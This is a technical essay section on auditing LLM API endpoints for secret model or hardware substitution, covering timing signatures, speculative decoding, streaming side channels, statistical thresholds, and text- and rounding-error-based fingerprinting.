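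### Quantisation formats

Quantisation shortens only the part of a step that reads the weights, so the percentage it saves depends on the load. On the two H100s in the running example, going from 8 to 4 bits would cut the calculated step time for a single 4,000-token conversation from 10.6 to 5.4 milliseconds (49%). With 32 such conversations in the batch, the step time would fall from 16.7 to 11.5 milliseconds (31%), a smaller percentage because the caches, which must also be read, stay the same size.

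Two formats with the same number of bits can also perform differently. SemiAnalysis compared two 4-bit formats, INT4 and NVFP4, for Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 on the same B200s, and found that the cost per token was 2.45 to 2.74 times lower with NVFP4 at the same speed per user. B200s can do arithmetic directly in NVFP4, which saves time that the bandwidth formula leaves out. If a provider switched to NVFP4 and used some of this gain to answer faster, customers would see a change in speed even though the weights took up about as much memory as before.

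### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding saves time because the large model can check all the small draft model's proposed tokens in one pass. As in prefill, this pass reads the large model's weights only once for the whole group, so it takes little longer than an ordinary decoding step. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. If it accepts them all, the same pass also produces the next token.

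Suppose the draft model proposes $k$ tokens, and the large model accepts each with probability $a$ as long as it has accepted those before it. The average number of tokens per pass is then

$$1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^k = \frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}.$$

The large model always supplies one token per pass itself. With four proposed tokens and an acceptance rate of 90%, a pass produces 4.1 tokens on average, compared with 1.9 at an acceptance rate of 50%. If drafting and checking together take 12 milliseconds per pass, the average time per token is 2.9 milliseconds at 90% acceptance and 6.2 milliseconds at 50%.

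Speed therefore depends on how predictable the text is. Even a small model can continue a list that begins "1, 2, 3", so the large model accepts most of its proposals. The large model rejects more of them when the answer is an unusual program or a list of random numbers. The same endpoint can be twice as fast on one prompt as on another, even with the same model, chip and load.

The distribution of gaps between tokens also changes shape. If the server sends tokens as soon as it accepts them, several arrive almost together, followed by a pause for the next pass. Each pass must still read the large model's weights, so the bandwidth bound applies to these pauses rather than to the gaps between individual tokens. An auditor could also ask for text that is hard to predict, which would bring the average time per token closer to that of ordinary decode. Some proposed tokens would still be accepted,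 because even a list of random numbers has predictable commas and spaces.

The benefit of multi-token prediction also depends on batch size. NVIDIA explains that small batches leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle, and that multi-token prediction uses this capacity to predict and check up to three additional tokens. A busy GPU has less idle capacity, so a provider might turn the feature off at peak hours. An auditor could then see tokens arrive in clusters at night and one at a time in the afternoon.

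#### A change in GPT-4

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) looked for such techniques in OpenAI's models. They timed several versions of GPT-4 producing the first 100 tokens of an answer. Some prompts had predictable answers, such as counting from 1 to 100, and others had less predictable ones, such as writing a program to check whether a number is prime.

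| Version | Speed on easy prompts compared with hard ones |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | The same |
| GPT-4 Turbo previews, November 2023 and January 2024 | 10% faster |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Twice as fast |

If an auditor alternates easy and hard prompts, load and network distance affect both about equally. A change in the ratio of their speeds is therefore better evidence of a change at the endpoint than a change in average speed is.

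Carlini and Nasr concluded that the later versions used some technique whose speed depends on the text, but they didn't determine which one. Speculative decoding or any of several related methods would explain the results. The Turbo versions were also new releases at a lower price, so the model and the serving software may have changed together.

Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) worked out from encrypted packets whether a server had used optimisations such as speculative decoding to generate particular tokens. They also found that hiding this information either reduces speed or uses more network bandwidth.

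### Streaming code and privacy defences

Streaming code interfered when Carlini and Nasr tried to tell two prompts apart from the timing of Claude 3 Opus's responses. They succeeded only 60% of the time at first, because Anthropic's server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. Each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so they could estimate how many tokens a packet held from its size. After this correction, they could distinguish the two prompts every time.

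Grouping tokens into packets also smooths the timing. If each inter-token time averages 20 milliseconds and varies independently with a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds, packets of five tokens arrive every 100 milliseconds on average with a standard deviation of about 9 milliseconds, so the relative variation falls from 20% to 9%. The clusters produced by speculative decoding become harder to see for the same reason.

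#### What providers changed after Whisper Leak

Some providers changed their streaming code to protect privacy. Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or began warning companies about their attack, Whisper Leak, in June 2025 and published it that November. They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about the legality of money laundering from unrelated questions. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the target questions with fewer false alarms. Guessing scores about 50%.

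For most of the 28 models, packet sizes were far more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, the score was 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone. Across all the models, the best score from timing ranged from 58% to 85%. Timing was slightly more informative than size for the three Gemini models, probably because Google sends many tokens at once, and it is hard to infer much about any one token from the size of a large group.

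OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft added random text as padding. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably to reduce the number of network messages rather than to protect privacy.

McDonald and Bar Or measured how much three defences helped:

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
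|---|---|---|
| Random padding, GPT-4o mini at Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens, GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Fake packets, GPT-4o mini at OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding result comes from real traffic recorded with the defence on and off. The researchers simulated the other two defences by altering existing recordings. The defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini, but groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models tested.

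Padding doesn't change when packets arrive, so it has little effect on a signature based only on timing. It makes tokens harder to count from packet sizes, provided the padding varies by about as much as one token adds to a packet. It could also hide the burst sizes that Pouryousef and colleagues found most informative, which would leave a network operator with only the weaker timing signature, though customers can still count the tokens in the text.

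Fake packets would change the inter-arrival times directly. In the simulation, they lowered the scores from timing alone by up to eight percentage points and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. A customer's software can decrypt the stream and discard the fakes, but a network operator can't. All these scores are for recognising the topic of a prompt. McDonald and Bar Or didn't test how the defences affect recognising the model.

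### Renewing the signature

An auditor can deal with drift by re-enrolment, which means recording a new signature to replace the old one. How often this is necessary varies widely between endpoints. Carlini and Nasr trained classifiers to distinguish two prompts on four commercial models, then repeated the test for a month without retraining. The classifiers for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet worked as well at the end as at the beginning, while those for GPT-4 Turbo slowly got worse. Those for GPT-3.5 Turbo worked well for about a month and then suddenly did no better than guessing, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

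These were signatures of prompts rather than models, but they depended on the same serving software. A fixed renewal schedule works badly, because monthly renewal would have been unnecessary for Claude and too late for GPT-3.5.

If a 2.77-fold gain in the MLPerf results came at a steady rate over six months and went entirely into faster answers, speed would rise by roughly 18.5% a month. A signature that tolerated a change of 8.5%, the median error when predicting the speed of an unfamiliar chip, would be out of date after about two weeks. At the slowest rate in the table, 1.21-fold over six months, it would last about two and a half months. The changes actually come in jumps, and SemiAnalysis notes that releases of engines and compute libraries can be only days apart.

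The auditor could instead renew the signature whenever the timing changes, but this can hide a substitution if the new recordings come from the endpoint under audit. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that checks an endpoint's answers every hour. The researchers tested it by changing the model or its settings on their own server. The monitor nearly always raised an alarm at the next check, then treated the changed endpoint as the new baseline and reported it as stable. This suits a monitor meant to detect changes, but if the customer dismissed the one alarm as a software update, every later check would compare the substitute with itself.

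A gradual substitution might go undetected if the auditor keeps renewing the signature. Suppose the claimed model takes 30 milliseconds per token, a smaller one takes 10, and all answers have the same length. If the provider moves another 5% of requests to the smaller model each week, the average falls by 1 millisecond a week, and after 20 weeks the smaller model answers every request. An auditor who renews the signature weekly and investigates only changes of more than 10% would never investigate, because the largest weekly change is 9%, from 11 to 10 milliseconds in the last week. An auditor who kept comparing against the original signature would investigate in the fourth week.

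Keeping the original signature isn't enough, because honest updates would eventually cross the threshold too. For an open model, the auditor can install new drivers and engines on a reference endpoint and see whether they produce a similar shift. SemiAnalysis also publishes the history of its benchmark results at fixed speeds per user, which shows roughly how much faster the software for a given model has become. The auditor still has to guess which versions the provider installed. For a closed model such as Claude or GPT, customers can't run a reference copy, so every new signature has to come from the developer or a company the developer allows to serve the model.

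## Running the comparison and reading the result

The procedure in this section is a proposal. It combines steps that researchers have tested separately, mostly in audits based on the text of answers. Nobody seems to have published a test of the full procedure.

The closest published protocol comes from Zhang and colleagues, who recommend it after their audit of resellers. The auditor checks the text in two ways, runs at least three sessions of a benchmark, and then looks up the company's registration. The auditor uses timing only in the benchmark sessions, flagging the endpoint if the coefficient of variation of its response times exceeds 15%. That limit may be too strict. Bian and colleagues measured 37% for GPT-4o over five days, so OpenAI's own service could fail. The protocol doesn't specify whether the limit applies to single requests or to session averages, which would vary less. It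 also uses the same limit for every model instead of comparing the suspect endpoint with a reference.

### Setting up the audit

The auditor first writes down the claim, for example "Llama 3.1 70B in 8 bits on H100s", then lists every matching configuration that the contract doesn't rule out. This claim leaves open the number of chips, the H100 version, the inference engine, the batch size and whether the system uses speculative decoding.

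For an open model, the auditor can get reference timings by renting the claimed chips and running the model under several engines and loads. For a closed model, if the reference is the developer's endpoint, the auditor doesn't know what hardware that endpoint runs on, so a match shows at most that a reseller's timing resembles the developer's.

The auditor should also compare the reference server with itself and check that the procedure raises no alarm. *KBF* (2026), a text-based method, compared 16 endpoints with themselves and raised no false alarms, but with so few comparisons the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). The auditor should then run a smaller model on the reference server and check that the procedure does raise an alarm. Zhang and colleagues tested their text checks this way, on three honest and three dishonest endpoints they had built.

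The tester then sends the same prompts to the suspect and the reference, with the same settings and from the same computer. The prompts are kept the same because Pouryousef and colleagues showed that the prompt also affects the gaps. Fixing the output length keeps a system from looking faster because its answers are shorter, as happened in the total run times that Krupp and colleagues measured.

Each prompt should start with new random characters to avoid the cache. *CacheSolidarity* found that caching saves more time on larger models, so a cache hit could make a large model's first token arrive as early as a small model's. Lin and colleagues instead waited at least two hours before repeating a prompt when they recorded the official endpoints. They measured from a single location and suggest using several in future. The auditor can use several locations if they time both endpoints from each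 one.

Sending one pair of requests an hour for a week gives 168 pairs and covers weekdays and a weekend. With 500-token answers, the suspect endpoint would produce 84,000 tokens, which would cost about eight cents at an illustrative $1 per million. Renting the reference server would cost far more.

### What alternating requests cancels

In each pair, the client sends one request to the suspect and one to the reference within a minute or so, in random order. Suppose the times to first token are

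$$s = a_s + q_s + c, \qquad r = a_r + q_r + c,$$

where $a$ is the time on an idle server, $q$ is the delay from the provider's load, and $c$ is the delay on the client's side, such as slow Wi-Fi. The difference is

$$s - r = (a_s - a_r) + (q_s - q_r).$$

Comparing the two requests cancels out the client's delay if that delay stays about the same for the minute between them. It doesn't cancel out random jitter or congestion on a part of the route that only one endpoint uses.

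The comparison still includes the effects of the providers' loads, $q_s$ and $q_r$. If these vary independently with a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds each, their difference has a standard deviation of 141 milliseconds. Using a private server as the reference removes $q_r$ but leaves $q_s$. The auditor can run the reference at several batch sizes to see how much of the timing difference load could explain, and include those batch sizes among the permitted configurations.

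Alternating between the endpoints helps less with inter-token times, because a constant delay on the client's side already cancels when one token's arrival time is subtracted from the next. It still helps reveal problems with the client. If both endpoints slow down at the same time, the auditor should check the client before suspecting either provider.

### Why 10,000 gaps may count as 40

A week of recordings contains tens of thousands of gaps between tokens, but the gaps are not independent measurements. The tokens in one answer belong to the same text and usually come from the same replica under a similar load. If that replica is busy, most of the gaps in the answer are long.

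Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview everyone on 20 streets instead of choosing people from all over a city. For $n$ answers with $m$ gaps each, they would calculate the effective sample size as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between gaps in the same answer. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between answers. With 20 answers of 500 gaps and a correlation of 0.5,

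$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 499 \times 0.5} \approx 40.$$

If the gaps have a standard deviation of 4 milliseconds, the average of 10,000 independent gaps would have a standard error of 0.04 milliseconds. These gaps are not independent, so the standard error of their average is about 0.63 milliseconds. Suppose the suspect and reference averages each come from 10,000 such gaps and differ by 0.5 milliseconds. An auditor who treated the gaps as independent would calculate a difference of almost nine standard errors and consider a mismatch proved. The correct figure is about 0.6 standard errors, which is no evidence of a mismatch.

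Longer answers barely increase the effective sample size. Cutting each answer from 500 gaps to 50 reduces it only from 40 to 39, while using the saved tokens for 180 more short answers raises it to about 390. These figures assume a correlation of 0.5, but the auditor can measure the real value on the reference endpoint.

Answers from the same hour may also resemble one another. If the correlation between their averages is 0.3, 20 answers from one hour provide about as much information as three from different hours. Two studies of text-based audits also support spreading out the requests. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang and colleagues found that evidence builds up across independent requests rather than within one long answer. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected changes better with five prompts sent ten times each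 than with one prompt sent 50 times.

The simplest safeguard is to reduce each answer to a few numbers, such as time to first token, average inter-token time and burstiness, and count each answer as one observation.

### Setting the threshold

The auditor could now test whether the two endpoints differ at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a permutation test, which would also work for timing. The auditor calculates the difference between the suspect's and the reference's averages, then randomly swaps the "suspect" and "reference" labels within the pairs and recalculates it. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. The auditor has to shuffle whole answers, because shuffling single tokens would bring back the error described above.

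A small p-value shows only that the endpoints differ, and endpoints run by honest providers often do. When Zhang and colleagues compared the text from pairs of providers serving the same model, their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and they attribute the differences to quantisation and kernels. The threshold therefore has to be set from the permitted configurations, so that an honest provider using any one of them has at most a 5% chance of being falsely flagged.

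In an invented example, a provider with two H100s and an older engine averages 12 milliseconds per token, and that average varies by 0.5 milliseconds from one audit to the next. The auditor wants to detect a substitute that averages 10 milliseconds with the same variation.

| Permitted configurations | Alarm if faster than | Chance of detecting the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, older engine (12 ms) | 11.2 ms | 99% |
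| Also H100s, newer engine (10.5 ms) | 9.7 ms | 26% |
| Also H200s (8.5 ms) | 7.7 ms | Almost zero |

An auditor who forgot about the newer engine would keep the threshold of 11.2 milliseconds and raise a false alarm in 91% of audits of honest providers that use that engine. Including the engine avoids these false alarms, but most substitutions then go undetected. The third row applies if the claim names only the model. Timing more requests would help only by reducing the 0.5-millisecond variation, and it couldn't distinguish the substitute from a permitted configuration with the same speed. The audit would improve more if the provider disclosed its engine and number of chips.

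*API-TAIL* measured both drawbacks on text. Its threshold is the highest needed for any of 16 to 19 permitted configurations. When the researchers left out five settings that discourage the model from repeating itself, one test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits. With those settings included, that test flagged no ordinary honest endpoint in more than 3.5% of audits. But two earlier detection methods, recalibrated for the same wide range of configurations, never detected a substitute answering a tenth of 200 requests.

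The auditor should fix the threshold and the number of requests before contacting the suspect endpoint, as Zhang and colleagues do in their text-based audit. Checking the result every day and stopping at the first alarm raises the false-alarm rate above the planned level. So does testing several properties. Four separate tests for faster, slower, differently shaped and suddenly changed timing, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, could have a combined rate of up to 20%. Setting each test's rate to 1.25% keeps the combined rate to at most 5%.

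### How often an alarm is right

Suppose an audit detects 85% of dishonest endpoints, raises false alarms on 5% of honest ones, and covers 1,000 endpoints, of which 2% are dishonest. It correctly flags 17 of the 20 dishonest endpoints, but it also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 17 of the 66 alarms, about one in four, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of dishonest endpoints, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

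$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

An alarm from the same audit would be far more convincing among unofficial resellers. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of 24 reseller endpoints (46%) failed the text test. If 46% of endpoints were dishonest, more than 90% of the alarms would be right. However, about 12% of the endpoints that passed would also be dishonest, compared with 0.3% in the first example.

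The value of repeating the audit on the 66 flagged endpoints depends on whether its errors are independent. If they were, about 14 dishonest endpoints and two or three honest ones would fail again, so roughly 85% of the second alarms would be right. But an honest provider with an unusually fast engine would fail every time, so a different kind of measurement, such as the effect of prompt length or the text of the answers, is more useful than a second run.

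### When only some requests go to another model

A provider that sends a tenth of its requests to a model that takes 30% less time per token barely changes the average. If the claimed model takes 20 milliseconds and the substitute takes 14, the average is

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 14 = 19.4 \text{ ms},$$

a fall of 3%. With enough answers, an auditor could measure 3% precisely, but many innocent causes are as large. If load also slowed every answer by 3%, the average would return to 20 milliseconds.

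Variation isn't a sensitive measure either. Suppose each model's answers vary by 2 milliseconds around that model's average. The coefficient of variation is then 10% for an honest endpoint and 14% for the mixture, so the mixture would still pass the 15% limit in Zhang and colleagues' protocol.

Looking for a second peak works better. Lin and colleagues expect that switching between models can produce two or more peaks in response times. The auditor should plot the average gap for each answer, because a histogram of individual gaps would blur the two speeds together. Even then, 20 fast answers among 200 may look like a bump on one side of the main peak, so counting the answers whose average falls below a limit set in advance is safer.

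Assuming bell-shaped distributions, about 2.3% of the claimed model's answers and 84% of the substitute's would take less than a limit of 16 milliseconds. In 200 answers, an endpoint serving only the claimed model would have four or five below the limit, and the mixture would have about 21. Raising an alarm at nine or more gives a false-alarm rate of about 4% and detects this substitution more than 99% of the time. A 3% slowdown would hardly matter, because the peaks would still be about six milliseconds apart.

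The count also gives an estimate of the diverted share. Zhang and colleagues use the formula

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{f-\alpha}{q-\alpha}$$

for text, where $f$ is the observed share of unusual answers, $\alpha$ the share expected from the claimed model and $q$ the share expected from the substitute. For 21 fast answers in 200, this gives (0.105 − 0.023) / (0.841 − 0.023), or about 10%. If the auditor doesn't know the substitute, setting $q$ to 1 gives a lower bound of about 8%.

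Large changes in load can hide the second peak by spreading out both groups. Dividing each answer's time by the median for that hour would remove slowdowns that affect the whole endpoint. *API-TAIL* does something similar for text, removing the shift common to all answers and then counting those that remain unusual. Dividing by the median would also remove the endpoint's overall speed, so the test couldn't detect complete substitution. Differences between replicas would remain, so an honest provider using old and new chips would still produce two peaks.

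A detection rate such as 85% applies only to a particular share of diverted requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) plots how often several text-based methods detect a 4-bit version of Gemma-2-9B as it answers a growing share of requests. Anyone who offers a timing audit should publish a similar curve.

### Sudden and gradual changes

Once the comparison has run for a few weeks, the auditor can monitor the daily difference between the suspect and the reference. One suitable method is CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which dates from 1954 and which Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest as an alternative to their own rule. If $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the endpoint was faster than its baseline on day $t$, then

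$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5),$$

and the auditor investigates when $C_t$ exceeds 4. One unusual day with a value of 3 adds only 2.5, and the total usually shrinks again on the following days. If the endpoint stays faster by three standard deviations, the alarm comes on the second day. A lasting change of one standard deviation takes about eight days. A second sum, with the sign of $z_t$ reversed, detects slowdowns.

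The baseline stays fixed, so CUSUM can also detect a provider that moves a few more requests to a smaller model every week. The rule that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used could miss such a gradual change because it compares two neighbouring periods of 24 hourly samples. It raises an alarm only when the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeds a fixed minimum. Even so, it found 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The method uses the probabilities that endpoints report for each token and can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure.

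Asking the provider may not settle the matter. When the researchers contacted four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

A public changelog can be more helpful. In their later study, Chauvin and colleagues sent test prompts to 53 endpoints every day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers had been stable for at least four days before it and stayed different for at least four days after it. Eight endpoints had such a change. Together AI had recorded the reason for one of them in its changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

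### Outcomes and next checks

Every timing result has both innocent and culpable explanations, so the auditor needs a further check before accusing or clearing a provider.

| Outcome | Innocent explanations | Culpable explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | The claim is true | A substitute with similar timing, or too few diverted requests to notice | Time prompts of several lengths and audit the text |
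| Faster | A new engine, speculative decoding, lighter load, or a faster chip that the claim permits | A smaller model, or stronger quantisation than the contract allows | Compare the speed with the claimed configuration's lower bound, and alternate predictable and unpredictable prompts |
| Slower | Heavy load, a speed limit, or a delay at a gateway | An older chip or fewer chips than promised | Compare the fastest answers from quiet hours over several days |
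| Changed shape | Several kinds of chip, new streaming code, or a new scheduler | Some requests go to another model | Undo the grouping of tokens, plot one average per answer, and compare the text of fast and slow answers |
| Sudden step | A software update, new permitted hardware, or a routing fault | The provider has replaced the model or chip | Read the changelog, ask the provider, and try the likely update on the reference endpoint |

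## Deliberate imitation and the evidence that timing lacks

A provider can delay a token it has computed, but it can't send one it hasn't computed yet. So if an answer arrives faster than the claimed model and chip could produce it, and the auditor has ruled out speculative decoding and stored answers, the claim is false. An answer at the expected speed shows only that the provider has something at least that fast.

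This usually helps a dishonest provider, because cheaper models tend to be faster. The decode bound gives a minimum of 10.4 milliseconds per token for the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits on two H100s, and 1.2 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter model. A provider that serves the smaller model can therefore add about nine milliseconds of delay per token to match the larger model's minimum. Heavy load also slows the smaller model, so a match may not be deliberate.

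Timing is harder to fake when the cheaper option is slower. A provider that promises H200s but uses A100s can't match the H200s' speed by adding delays. It would have to use more chips or smaller batches, which cost money, or a smaller model, which the text of the answers could reveal.

### Whether timing is hard to manipulate

Alhazbi and colleagues, by contrast, describe inter-token times as "inherently difficult to manipulate" and count this as an advantage over methods that analyse the text, which a dishonest company can alter. They consider a reseller that claims to offer a leading model, secretly forwards every prompt to another company's service, and blocks questions about the model's identity. They assume that this reseller can't disguise the timing, because randomising it would make the service worse and customers suspicious. None of their experiments includes a reseller that tries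 to disguise its timing.

The assumption is reasonable if the hidden model is already as slow as the claimed one, because any further delay would make the answers slower than customers expect. But if the hidden model is faster, the provider can delay its answers to match the promised speed, and customers will still get the speed they paid for. Customers are also used to irregular timing from honest providers, whose load and grouping of tokens vary.

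A provider that matches another model's average speed might still be given away by other features that the classifier uses, such as burstiness and the order of long and short gaps. However, a legitimate update to the serving software also changes these features, so an auditor who treated every unusual timing pattern as a disguise would accuse honest providers.

### What the text can show

A delay doesn't change what a model writes. Customers can read the answers, so they can test the model's identity using evidence that timing doesn't provide.

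*API-TAIL* measures how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The auditor runs the claimed model on the returned text and notes the probability it gives to each token. The surprise $s_t$ of token $t$ is the negative logarithm of that probability, so an unlikely word scores high. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprise $H_t$ to expect at that point and its variance $\sigma_t^2$. The score for the whole answer is

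$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

If the auditor expects a total surprise of 200 with a standard deviation of 12, an answer with a total of 248 has a score of 4.

An honest provider may use a higher temperature than the auditor expects, which makes all its answers somewhat more surprising. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than the permitted configurations would produce. The limit was between five and eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length.

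The researchers tested the method in 2026 on 26 ordinary honest endpoints from independent providers, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated providers that divert a tenth of 200 requests to a substitute. The method detected this in at least 69% of audits in 13 of 16 settings, each a combination of a substitute, a claimed model and a type of request. All three exceptions involved the same substitute, the previous release of the claimed model:

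| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts relative | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Timing would probably miss this substitute too, because the two releases have the same number of parameters.

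The method tolerates honest changes only if they resemble the configurations used to set the limit. It flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt (standing instructions that the customer doesn't see) in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, but endpoints with 4-bit weights almost always passed with short answers. Customers who paid for 16-bit weights would count that as a failure of the audit, though those who don't mind quantisation would not.

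#### Asking a model to choose

The auditor needs the weights to run the claimed model, so they can't use this test for Claude or GPT. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the response text and a trusted endpoint for comparison, such as the developer's own. The auditor repeatedly asks a model to choose at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models strongly favour some answers, and these preferences differ between models, so the share of each answer can identify the model.

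Suppose the trusted endpoint answers "red" 600 times and "blue" 400 times, and the suspect answers "red" 15 times and "blue" 35 times. Red makes up 58.6% of the pooled answers, so the suspect should have said "red" about 29 times. The chi-squared statistic, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, is 17.7. If both endpoints had the same preference, a difference this large would occur less than once in 30,000 audits.

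The full audit sends five such questions 50 times each. Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, and the replacements gave clearly stronger evidence of a mismatch than endpoints that served the claimed model. For the four claimed models they examined in detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. In simulations, the fingerprints could also identify the substitute and estimate the share of requests it answered.

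This method often rejects the right model after an honest change of configuration. The researchers tested minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt or adjusting the sampling settings, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of audits under each one, but other models often failed. Under moderate changes, such as asking for answers in lower case, DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1%. A rejection therefore means that the endpoint behaves differently from the reference, and the auditor still has to find out why. The researchers also warn that a reseller might recognise the five questions and send only those to the right model.

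Single-token fingerprints need even less output because each request asks for one word, such as a random number between 1 and 100. About a hundred requests are enough to keep both the false acceptance and false rejection rates below 11%. The method compares the distance between two fingerprints with a fixed threshold, so it can't tell a large change in settings from a change of model.

#### Making the permitted configurations part of the claim

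*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents, which are programs that use a model to read, edit and run code. A provider can switch the model's reasoning mode on or off, or add instructions, without changing the model. Three earlier text tests rejected every service that honestly claimed to run Qwen3.5-27B but had reasoning switched off. When the researchers tested their own signals against only the default configuration, quadrupling the number of tasks raised the average false-accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

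A wider tolerance wouldn't have solved this, because three of the honest configurations differed from the default by 4.6 to 13.5 standardised units, while three altered versions of the model differed by only 1.7 to 3.1. The same can happen with timing, where a new inference engine may change the speed more than a new chip does.

CertClaim instead lists six to nine authorised configurations and records the model's behaviour in each. The auditor then gives the service coding tasks, compares several kinds of evidence with every configuration, and rejects the claim only if no single configuration can explain all the evidence. The false accusation rate was consistent with the 5% target in all 18 test settings. The area under the curve (the chance that a randomly chosen substitute looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service) averaged 0.992, against less than 0.77 for each of the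 six earlier methods. CertClaim performed worst on models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model.

A timing audit could use the same rule. Suppose a contract allows the 70-billion-parameter model in 8 bits on either one or two H100s:

| Configuration | Calculated decode, per token | Calculated prefill, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted: 8 bits, two H100s | 10.4 ms | 71 ms |
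| Permitted: 8 bits, one H100 | 20.9 ms | 141 ms |
| Not permitted: 4 bits, one H100 | 10.4 ms | 141 to 283 ms |

An endpoint with a decode time of 10.4 milliseconds and a prefill time of 141 milliseconds would pass if each time were tested separately, because each matches one of the two permitted configurations. It would fail a joint test because neither configuration has both times. A real audit would also have to allow for load and software overhead.

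### Reading the chip from rounding errors

The text tests so far reveal little about the chip. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) try to identify it from tiny numerical differences. A computer rounds after each calculation, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. If it keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Different chips and kernels add the same numbers in different orders, which slightly changes the model's output scores.

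The auditor asks the model for random words and collects the scores it gives to the candidates for each token. A classifier trained on known platforms then checks the digits of those scores for patterns. The auditor has to know the model and run it on every candidate platform, which takes about 60,000 tokens per platform.

In one test, the classifier chose among 18 combinations of three NVIDIA GPUs, two 16-bit number formats and three attention kernels, and was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. With the serving engine SGLang on rented servers, it was over 99% accurate on 16 combinations involving two GPUs. It also distinguished AMD's MI300X from the H100 and two other NVIDIA chips running Llama-3.1-70B.

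The classifier did much worse when the language model was missing from its training data. Its accuracy at identifying which of four number formats was in use ranged from 23% to 60%, compared with 25% for guessing. An auditor therefore has to identify the model before trying to identify the chip, as with timing.

Load causes problems here too, because the batch size changes the order of the calculations. The auditor needs separate recordings for every common batch size and doesn't know which one the provider is using. Many endpoints also return scores for at most the 20 most likely tokens, while several of the tests used 256, and some endpoints return no scores at all. Small random changes to the scores could also hide the pattern.

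Rounding errors and timing may complement each other. The H100 and H200 differ only in their memory, so the same software would probably make the same rounding errors on both, but timing could in principle distinguish them. Conversely, rounding errors could distinguish an H100 from another maker's chip that happens to run at the same speed.

In a test with an image-recognition model, changing the CUDA version did not measurably change the results. An update that changes timing may therefore leave the rounding errors unchanged, but a new kernel can change both.

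### Recomputing the answer

An auditor with the model's weights can also repeat the provider's calculation and compare the results. But the results don't match exactly even when the provider is honest. Researchers gave Qwen-3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, deal with this by measuring how large each mismatch is. Most inference engines choose a token by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value for the random-number generator. If the auditor has the same seed, almost nothing is left to chance, and more than 98% of tokens match. For the rest, the method calculates

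$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\hat t$ is the token the auditor would have chosen, $t^*$ is the one the provider returned, $\ell$ is the model's score, $g$ is the random number and $T$ is the temperature. If the auditor's totals are 12.1 for "cat" and 12.0 for "dog", an honest provider could easily have returned "dog" because of rounding. A word with a total of 7 would be much harder to explain.

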